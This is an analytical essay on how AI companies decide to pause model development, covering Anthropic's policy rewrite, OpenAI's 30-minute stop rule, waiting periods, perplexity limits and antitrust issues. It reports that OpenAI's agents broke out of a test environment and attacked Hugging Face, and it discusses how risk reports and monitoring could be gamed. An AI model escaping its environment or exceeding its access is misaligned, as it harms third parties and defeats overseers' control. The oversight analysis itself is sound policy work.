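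This is a weak claim about broken promises, because no company made the promise. Anyone deciding today what threshold would have been set in 2020 also knows what models have done since, and can choose one that models have already passed. The proposal's supporters accept that people may dispute whether a model really met a given condition, but they think potential danger is enough to require a pause.

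Standards can drift, so that behaviour that would once have seemed a reason to stop everything becomes an ordinary finding in a technical report. Researchers may have learned that a model that deceives people in a test is less dangerous than they had thought, in which case the old threshold was poor and a pause would have been a mistake. Or they may have grown used to such behaviour. A company that had published a written rule would at least have to say why it no longer applied, though the rule would not settle which explanation is right.

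### Rules that a company can amend

A company can usually rewrite its own rules, so critics conclude that its promise to pause tacitly depends on its leaders still thinking a pause is a good idea when the time comes. Anthropic gave these critics a strong example in February 2026, when it dropped its general promise to pause.

A voluntary rule can change a decision even though the objection is right that the company can break it. In the numerical example, the executive sees a gain of 10 from pausing and feels a loss of 12, so she would lose 2 by obeying. If amending the rule would bring the company a loss of more than 2, she does better to pause. The size of that loss depends on who would notice, how long an amendment would take and whether anyone outside the company could object.

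The risk to its reputation is part of what discourages a company from weakening its pause rule. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz read the rewrite as Anthropic basically giving up on hard commitments. Still, he thought it showed "higher integrity" to drop them openly than to break them silently later, and especially than to change the policy quietly just before a release. If other critics agree, a company can reduce the damage by amending its rule long before a particular model makes the change look self-serving. Concern for its reputation would then protect the rule best in the last weeks before a launch, when the pressure to change it is greatest.

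A notice period would add to this protection. If amendments took effect only after 90 days, a company that learned of its rival's release three weeks before its own launch could not change the rule in time. The delay would do little if the same executives could waive it. Christiano called Anthropic's original requirement of publication and board approval for amendments "much better than nothing", though he would have preferred effective independent oversight.

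A law could make a company's commitment much harder to amend, but only if the law itself specifies what the commitment must say. If the law only requires a company to follow its published framework, the company can publish a weaker one and still comply. Model Republic observes that Anthropic had endorsed California's SB 53, and describes the company's later rewrite of its framework as a kind of failure current laws cannot address. A commenter who returned to Hubinger's essay in early 2025 similarly concluded that it was wrong to call voluntary policies "pauses done right", but that the phrase might be roughly right for policies that governments enforced, preferably internationally.

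Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggested that regulators use the best companies' commitments to help set standards for the whole industry. Such a standard would reduce the pressure on a company to amend its rule, since a rival with a comparable model would have to stop at the same threshold.

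## The case for a fresh human decision

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise that came closest to an automatic pause on its own models. The company had worked under that promise for two and a half years, so it had experience that most people arguing about such rules lack, but it also had a commercial interest in dropping it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, published a longer and franker account the same day.

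### What the old promise achieved

Anthropic credited the old policy with some successes. To meet its requirements for models that might help a novice make a biological weapon, the company built classifiers, separate filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers. It switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025, at a cost it considered reasonable. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something like the policy. The work needed help from many teams with different managers and priorities, and a public requirement gave them a reason to cooperate.

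The next set of requirements looked much harder. People at Anthropic generally understood that, once models became capable enough, the company would have to protect their weights from state-backed thieves. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

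Karnofsky noticed that this distant goal did not motivate people the way the earlier one had. Staff could attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Anthropic could have defined the requirements to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

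Suppose three biologists must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they know that a "yes" will stop development for a year or more. Even if they are honest, they may ask for one more test before saying "yes" but accept a "no" without further testing.

Karnofsky says he felt this kind of pressure inside Anthropic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, and he saw little public benefit in doing so. He describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result.

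One insider's testimony about pressure doesn't establish that anyone reached a wrong finding. The admission is easier to believe because it is unflattering to Anthropic, but it also supports the change Karnofsky wanted. If he is right, the people who make the finding feel more pressure when the response would be more damaging to the company.

Anthropic made candour easier by ensuring that a bad conclusion in one of its Risk Reports does not by itself stop anything. A company could instead keep the automatic trigger and let outsiders with nothing to lose decide whether a threshold has been crossed, but suitable outsiders are hard to find. Karnofsky explains that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's work. He also expects government agencies to avoid commenting publicly on a particular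 company's practices.

### Pausing alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributed the change to a collective action problem. The combined risk from all developers is what matters to society, and a careful company that stops while others continue may make the world less safe. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

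Karnofsky adds that a company may lose the ability to rule out a danger long before it can prove the danger to anybody else. Anthropic calls the period in between a "zone of ambiguity" and places its own biology results there. Its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that developers release stronger models before the studies finish.

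If doubt alone triggers a pause, the pause begins when rivals and governments have the least reason to think it necessary. Karnofsky expects that they would consider Anthropic deluded and that competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thinks a company that is winning has more credibility when it proposes that everyone stop.

Williams and Freund are more hopeful about what Anthropic could have achieved by pausing alone. They think a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the risks seriously, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. They don't expect the same reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying deployment. They also argue that if Anthropic really believes the problem is collective, it should push harder for regulation.

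The disagreement is about how much evidence the audience would need. Karnofsky accepts that it could sometimes be right for a company to pause alone, even as a way to raise the alarm, and he has written a private document describing the circumstances. But he has very little confidence that he could turn them into a precise rule, because they depend on the political climate and on who would find the available evidence convincing. If he is right, someone has to weigh these factors when the time comes. However, because the document is private, outsiders cannot hold a company to the criteria in it.

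### How the exception clause grew

The old policy already allowed an exception to pausing alone. When companies first considered conditional commitments, METR suggested that they let themselves continue if other developers posed an unacceptable risk and they had exhausted other means of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. A company using the exception would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own work was no longer safe.

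Anthropic's 2023 exception was narrower, covering only an extreme emergency. *Responsible Scaling Comparing Government Guidance and Company Policy*, a review of Anthropic's first policy by the think tank IAPS, found no mention of communicating with governments except in this case.

In October 2024, the second version extended the exception to ordinary competitors with weaker safeguards. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its own safeguards in response, it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out that the exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

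Version 3.0 made the exception the default. Previously, Anthropic began with strict future requirements and could relax them if its competitors were lax. It now begins with looser requirements and adds stricter safeguards if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. When competitors are lax, the two versions may permit the same conduct, but under the old one somebody had to invoke the exception before the looser requirements applied, whereas they now apply if nobody acts.

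Karnofsky considered keeping the old promise and invoking the exception if the promise ever required a pause. He thought this would leave staff with two incompatible plans for the same work. He also disagreed with people who hoped invoking the exception would cause useful public alarm. He expected nobody to react and other developers to learn that they could abandon a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

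### The finding is already a judgement

A separate argument for human decisions would apply even if Anthropic had no rivals. An automatic trigger responds to a finding, and if a person has to weigh uncertain evidence to make that finding, the procedure as a whole is not automatic.

A company can try to avoid this by setting its tests in advance, but Anthropic found that difficult. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company gave up prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer its first policy required, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques.

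Anthropic also decided that one of its original triggers was wrong. Under its first policy, a model that showed certain abilities to replicate itself and adapt without human help would automatically have needed stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company concluded that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not justify the safeguards, and it replaced the trigger with a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation. If Anthropic was right, a rule that nobody could amend would have required burdensome safeguards for little benefit. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had changed a trigger for this reason or because its models were getting close to it.

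Anthropic's statement of 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, showed the difficulty most clearly. One of its thresholds was a model's ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher who works remotely. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 replaced the threshold, but by July Anthropic was describing the new one as difficult to operationalise too.

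This argument establishes less than it may seem to, because a rule can fix the response even when the finding requires judgement. A jury's verdict is a judgement, for example, but the law can still fix the sentence that follows a conviction. Likewise, a company can leave the finding to three biologists and still forbid anyone to weigh it against lost sales. Karnofsky's worry also applies here, since jurors who think a fixed sentence is too harsh may hesitate to convict.

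### Responding to doubt

Supporters of automatic triggers can answer the measurement argument by reversing the burden of proof. The response would start whenever the company could not rule out the danger, so an ambiguous result would be enough to trigger it.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stronger biological safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had waited for such evidence, it would have gone all that time without the safeguards. OpenAI took precautions on a similar basis in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

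Anthropic also avoided relying on the subjective judgement about Opus 4.6. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model that was clearly more capable. Staff therefore had to compare the two models, which is easier than deciding whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher.

How far a company should go in responding to doubt depends on the downsides of the response. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units. Filters that remove most of this risk, with downsides of 2 units, are clearly worthwhile. A pause of several years with downsides of 30 units is not, even if it removes the risk completely. If the chance of danger were 40 percent, the expected harm would be 40 units and the same pause would be worthwhile.

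A company in the zone of ambiguity may be unable to tell a probability of 10 percent from one of 40 percent. It can adopt the filters without knowing, but whether it should pause depends on the probability. A rule that responds to every doubt would require the pause either way. People who fear an irreversible catastrophe would put the harm far above 100, which would justify pausing at either probability. They disagree with Anthropic about the size of the harm at least as much as about how to write rules.

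Reversing the burden of proof also leaves the perverse incentive in place, because staff who want to avoid a pause still have a reason to claim that they have ruled the danger out. Under version 2.2, Anthropic already had to treat a model as dangerous if it could not make the case that the model was safe, and Karnofsky felt the pressure under that version.

### Three options for Anthropic

Williams and Freund considered what Anthropic could have done once it doubted that it could meet its own requirements. It could have kept the promise and paused when the time came, but it would have fallen behind other developers and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, but it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the existing risk, even if they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained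 why, and introduced other measures.

They preferred to see the promise dropped because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. They first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, but came to view it more favourably because of the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic sets itself and does not treat as hard commitments.

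Their preference rests partly on their view that Anthropic was already unlikely to pause, so they saw less to lose in dropping the promise. Someone who thought there was a one in four chance that the company would have paused when it mattered could reasonably consider the loss serious. Dropping the promise also doesn't remove the temptation to understate marginal risk, since Anthropic may still justify a release by pointing to its competitors.

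Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent. They noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

There is some early evidence about how well such goals work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters. The method had to at least match the combined performance of all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding such flaws. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This fits Karnofsky's view that people respond best to goals that are ambitious but achievable. But Anthropic had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of meeting, and it assessed the result itself. Its success is weak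 evidence of how the company would behave if a goal required it to give up a launch.

### Lost trust

Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments because of the change. The exception had always been in the policy, but the company gave many people the impression that its promise to pause was binding and did not correct them.

One critic reported hearing Anthropic employees say more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Another said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

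Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression. He said his own writing had always presented conditional commitments as a route to regulation and had generally discussed exceptions. He supposed there was some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but was surprised that he had seen so few details about who had promised what and who had relied on it.

The documents partly support both sides. Karnofsky's 2024 primer discussed an escape clause, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) stated the commitment in its opening sentence and put the exception in a footnote. Someone who read only the summary could easily have concluded that the promise was firm.

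Critics also asked why Anthropic had not waited until the promise required a pause. Karnofsky answered that the old policy was distorting the company's work every day, and that abandoning the promise at the last moment would have sent a much worse signal to other developers.

Some people saw no point in commitments that a company could revise at any time. He replied that he had started pushing for this revision in February 2025 and that it had taken a great deal of effort. He wants future revisions to meet some resistance, though less than this one did. His answer supports the old rule more than he acknowledges, because the pressure before a launch may last only weeks, and a rule that takes a year to change can outlast it. Anthropic has since amended the new policy four times, mostly in modest ways.

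### What the signer knows and wants

A person who decides at the time can use information that the people who wrote the rule did not have. Whether the decision is better depends on how much of that information reaches the person who signs, and on what they stand to lose by stopping.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This commitment has no threshold or test, so stopping would depend on a change of mind by people whose company would suffer as a result.

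In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that he sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks that, if Anthropic could not build AI safely, he would realise this and stop. He values the risk reports companies have published so far, but doubts that anyone could specify one that would be hard for a company to game. A board that relied on a gamed report could approve an unsafe release in good faith.

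In the same essay, however, Amodei used his discretion to slow down. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic would also delay training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It did this nine months after dropping its general promise to pause, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to.

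But this is only one decision, and its timing makes it hard to interpret. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in what KTVU describes as the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei published his essay eleven days later, when the announcement could no longer affect those proceeds. Outsiders cannot know whether he would have made the same announcement before the listing.

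If Anthropic adopted Williams and Freund's suggestion of mandatory board sign-off for its more capable models, the decision would no longer rest with the executives who run the launch. Directors might still depend on those executives for much of their information. But under version 3.4 of the company's policy, the board also receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Reports, and one of them may notice if the directors have received a misleading account.

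Amodei now hopes to formalise the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. The company also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If it does, it will be writing rules after its first discretionary pause, with a better idea of what it would give up by following them.

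## Designs that stop automatically and restart only on approval

A company can require work on a model to stop without anyone's approval when staff cannot rule out a danger, and to resume only when a named person or body approves. If the executive who must approve the restart is on a long flight, the work still stops, but nobody can restart it until she lands.

These designs treat stopping and restarting differently because a needless stop usually does less harm than a wrong decision to continue. Pausing a safe training run for a day delays it by a day, but letting a dangerous run continue may cause irreversible harm. Suppose a one-day pause does 1 unit of harm and prevents 200 units if the run is dangerous. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is greater than 1 in 200. More generally, it is worthwhile when that chance exceeds the harm done by the pause divided by the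 harm it would prevent. In this example, a company that cannot tell whether the chance is 10 percent or 40 percent should pause either way.

A 30-day pause at the same daily cost would be justified only if the chance were above 15 percent, so an automatic stop keeps costs low only if someone can review it quickly.

The calculation also changes if people depend on what the company switches off. Nobody outside a company relies on a half-trained model, but hospitals might use a finished one to detect intruders in their computer systems. If switching it off for a day exposes patients to 50 units of harm, the chance of danger has to exceed 25 percent to justify doing so. For such a service, the company might do better to restrict only the dangerous uses.

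Frequent false alarms are a problem even when each pause is short. If each pause loses the company 1 unit and only 1 alarm in 1,000 is real, the company loses 1,000 units to prevent a harm of 200. Staff may also get used to dismissing alarms and dismiss the real one.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a rule for automatically stopping training runs and evaluations in August 2026, the month after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI's monitoring tools should alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the teams cannot determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the run or evaluation.

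Suppose an alert reaches the teams at two in the morning. Under OpenAI's rule, the run would stop at half past two if staff still didn't know what had happened. If a pause needed an executive's approval instead, the run would continue while staff investigated and then while they tried to wake the executive, because nobody had yet shown that it was dangerous.

The rule makes stopping the default. A researcher who wants the run to continue has to show that the alert is false, whereas previously a colleague who wanted to stop it would have had to show that the alert was real. Without the deadline, the researcher could keep asking for more checks while the run continued.

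If staff can quickly prove that an alert is false, the run continues under either arrangement. OpenAI's rule matters when the evidence is unclear or the person with authority is asleep. However, the teams have to carry out the pause, so the run may continue if none of them reads the alert and no software stops it.

Someone also has to decide what counts as proof of a false alarm, and a tired engineer may accept a weak explanation. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic came from findings that could have led to a years-long pause. Staff will probably find it easier to admit uncertainty if they expect a pause to last only a few hours.

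That expectation depends on how the pause ends, and Forlini reports no matching rule for restarts. If the team that paused the run can also restart it, OpenAI has automated the stop without requiring anyone else's approval to continue. If a committee has to approve the restart, the engineers may be more reluctant to pause in the first place.

OpenAI's precautions also require extra computing when no alarm goes off. The company said its new controls together would add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for some parts of training.

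### Waiting periods

A waiting period takes effect without anyone having to suspect a problem. Anthropic announced a trial of one on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that whenever the company finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait begins when training ends, whatever the model's test results. Research on safety and security is exempt.

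Dario Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposes 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. He is concerned about full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human participation and the successor can do the same. He distinguishes this from using AI to help human developers.

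A fixed wait slows development most when development is fastest. Suppose a company needs 120 days of work with its newest model to build the next one. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle by half, to 180 days. If AI later reduces the work to 20 days, the same wait quadruples the cycle to 80 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen it to 34 days. The real delays would be shorter, because researchers could carry on with an older model during the wait.

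A waiting period begins automatically and ends automatically on a set date. On the fifteenth day, Anthropic may use the new model for capability research unless someone decides otherwise. If two weeks of testing produce ambiguous results, the research goes ahead, whereas a design that required approval to continue would keep it on hold.

Even a waiting period needs judgement, because someone has to decide which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. A tool that helps the new model find errors in computer code could serve safety or advance the frontier. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software developer, objects that Anthropic makes these decisions itself. The developer trusts a restriction only if code enforces it, and he compares the 14-day rule to the written instructions he gives his coding agents, one of which ignored a rule in capital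 letters.

Outside evaluators working inside the company could check how staff use a new model, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks AI companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

Other critics think the proposed waits are far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States does not have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably needed. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the race with China allowed. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want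 to go further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Their bill would ban superintelligent AI permanently, so there would be no restart to approve.

### The proposals of November 2026

The longer waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei proposed for legislation on the most advanced models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on a shared measure of progress. On 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of capability thresholds.

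| Proposal | What takes effect without a new decision | What still needs a decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Amodei: risk assessments** | A company must assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally | Whether to act on the assessment |
| **Amodei: tests and audits** | Government or licensed testers must examine the model | Whether to block its training, internal use or release |
| **Amodei: embedded evaluators** | Evaluators receive employee-like access | What to do about their findings |
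| **Amodei: speed limit** | The wait of 60 to 90 days begins and ends | Whether to extend it |
| **Amodei: pacing** | A model above a capability threshold may not proceed without the required safeguards | Where to set the threshold, and whether a model meets the requirements |
| **Altman and Brockman** | Progress stops at each threshold | Whether safeguards are sufficient, and how far the limits may rise |
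| **Pachocki** | Developers stop at a common limit | Whether monitoring has improved enough to continue |

Amodei's plan would let a regulator block training, but companies could continue by default. To stop them, officials would have to find an unacceptable risk and then, according to the outline in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), follow a defined administrative process. If the model that might help a novice build a weapon gave ambiguous test results, the company could presumably continue training while officials argued.

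Amodei's pacing principle comes closer to an automatic stop. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each, and it would block any model that crossed a threshold without them. It would not have to show that the model posed an imminent danger. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, and suggests CAISSI, the AI safety body within the American standards institute NIST, as the agency. The outline does not specify whether the law would make the block take effect as soon as a model crossed a threshold or require a fresh order each time.

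In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also write that the developer should have to show that sufficient safeguards are in place before progressing beyond each threshold. For the first threshold, they say the criteria should focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They also call for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

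They call for common standards but don't name a body to write them or judge whether a company has met them. They also accept that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". If each company judged its own safeguards, the chief executive could approve his own demonstration, much as he can under OpenAI's existing framework. Altman presented the plan as a high-level idea and wrote that "the details will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

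### A number that could stop a training run

Pachocki's measure, perplexity, could make the stop almost entirely automatic. It measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Pachocki gives the logarithm of this figure, which researchers calculate by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower scores mean better predictions.

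The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the scores of OpenAI's models on text from its internal codebase that the company had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models scored below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If these scores are natural logarithms, a drop from 0.99 to 0.70 would mean that perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.0.

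If developers agreed on a limit of 0.70, a company could measure the score during training and stop the run when it reached that number, before anyone asked the model about biology. Pachocki proposes that developers then wait until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone". He suggests a successor to the tools that now monitor models' written reasoning. People would probably have to judge when the pause could end.

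He has not yet proposed such a number, or a date for the first limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. These omissions are serious because the pause would be meaningless if the milestone were easy to reach, or permanent if it were impossible.

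The scores are also hard to compare between companies. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that they depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into pieces, so two equally capable models can have very different scores. Microsoft's head of AI raised a similar objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Developers could partly solve this by using the same secret test text and calculating the score per character.

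The objection that perplexity may not track danger is harder to answer. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason in writing makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop at the 0.71 limit and still build a much more dangerous model by teaching it to reason better. O'Shei would rather test what models do in isolated environments, including whether they respect limits on their access.

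Altman and Brockman reply that developers should use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers it a good candidate for one of several measures. If either a low perplexity or a bad result on another test could stop a run, the rule would be harder for the company to evade. But there would also be more false alarms, and someone would have to interpret the additional tests.

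### Competition law

An agreement among rivals to stop at the same threshold could count as a cartel under American competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could regard a joint promise to slow AI development as a restriction of output. If the court found that the agreement had no purpose other than restricting output, the agreement would be illegal however good the safety argument for it. If the restriction accompanied a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh the restriction's benefits for competition against its harms. Even then, showing that the pause had made people safer would probably not be enough.

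Holland & Knight contrasts an agreement to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second carries less legal risk, but it doesn't commit the companies to stop together. An automatic trigger firm enough to reassure rivals that everyone will stop is also strong evidence of an agreement to restrict output. Pachocki's plan looks especially open to legal challenge because it relies on developers committing to common limits.

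Existing law protects joint commitments only partially. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, covers some joint research. Amodei acknowledged this difficulty in his first essay on pacing, in September, and suggested that the government could mediate between companies or waive antitrust restrictions.

His November plan largely avoids the problem, because a statute would require companies to stop without their needing an agreement with each other. But Congress would have to pass that statute, and Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and may revive it, though the White House may resist.

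### Vague thresholds and friendly auditors

On 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. He expected that if its supporters did not work out the mechanisms, policymakers would later turn to flawed ones. On 30 November, Amodei gave a number for the waiting period but none for the capability thresholds.

The law can reasonably leave those numbers to an agency, which can revise them as tests improve, but the rule then depends partly on the agency's discretion. The effect of a vague threshold also depends on who has the burden of proof. If an official must prove that the novice's model has crossed the threshold, the company benefits from the vagueness. If the company must prove that it hasn't, every doubtful model stops, and the company has a reason to ask for a clearer threshold.

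A precise threshold can also be set at the wrong level. Hot Air, which is hostile to Amodei, reports that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The laws in California and New York use 10^26, and Hot Air puts today's most advanced models at about 10^27. A company using a hundredth of the leaders' computing power could therefore have to meet the same requirements. If the report is accurate, this objection applies mainly to the duties to assess and test models. The waiting period would apply only to a significantly more capable model, so it would rarely affect a small company behind the leaders.

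Hot Air also predicts that Anthropic's friends would do the auditing, because so many safety specialists have financial or personal connections with the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged a milder version of this problem. Amodei's plan allows evaluators to come directly from the government, which would weaken those connections if the government could recruit enough specialists. Until it can, it is easier to trust an imperfect auditor with a waiting period than with a capability threshold, because the auditor would have to check when training ended and how staff used the model, but would not have to judge whether it was dangerous.

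## How the pauses of 2025 and 2026 were decided

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at least nine pauses, delays or withheld releases. In May 2025, Anthropic had also strengthened the safeguards on a new model as a precaution, without stopping work. For each decision, it matters whether the company had written a trigger in advance, who made the finding, who ordered the stop and what ended it.

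### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger biological safeguards switched on as a precaution. Because the safeguards were ready, doubt about the model did not lead to a pause, which is roughly what supporters of automatic triggers hope for. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for both the finding about the model and the judgement that the safeguards were adequate.

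However, version 2.2 was only days old, and it had narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. Anthropic no longer had to show that it could stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. Outsiders cannot tell whether this amendment affected the launch, because they don't know whether Anthropic already met the wider standard. If it didn't, the earlier wording would have required interim measures or a delay.

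### OpenAI's pauses in July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. A limited group within OpenAI was using the model when new kinds of failure appeared. OpenAI's tests had missed these failures, so a rule that relied on those tests would not have triggered a pause. The company paused access and used what it had learned to write new tests.

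The next day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to KTVU, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier, so the victim found it first.

OpenAI responded by stopping its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, and staff then decided case by case which other work could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, on its latest models intended for release. During this two-week pause, it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring.

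In August OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the attack and early evidence about its forthcoming model, Astra. In September it linked the two-week pause only to the attack. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the company's first halt to July, before it reached its finding about Astra.

No published threshold required either the restrictions in the research clusters or the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for what a model can do, but the company was reacting to what its agents had done. In August it acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework. One result was the 30-minute rule for pausing training runs, an automatic trigger written after people had already stopped the work.

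### Astra

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra was the closest any company came to a pause forced by a written rule. After several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

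Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber capabilities.

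The framework's instruction to "halt further development" applies to a model that has reached the Critical level. OpenAI had found only that Astra might have reached it, so the company acted earlier than the wording required. But it did not halt development entirely. On 18 August, some training and testing of Astra was continuing under the new controls, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

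OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In the meantime, it trained and tested at a smaller scale and decided what security the large run would need. It restarted the run once those requirements were in place. OpenAI set the requirements during the pause, when it already knew the consequences of further delay.

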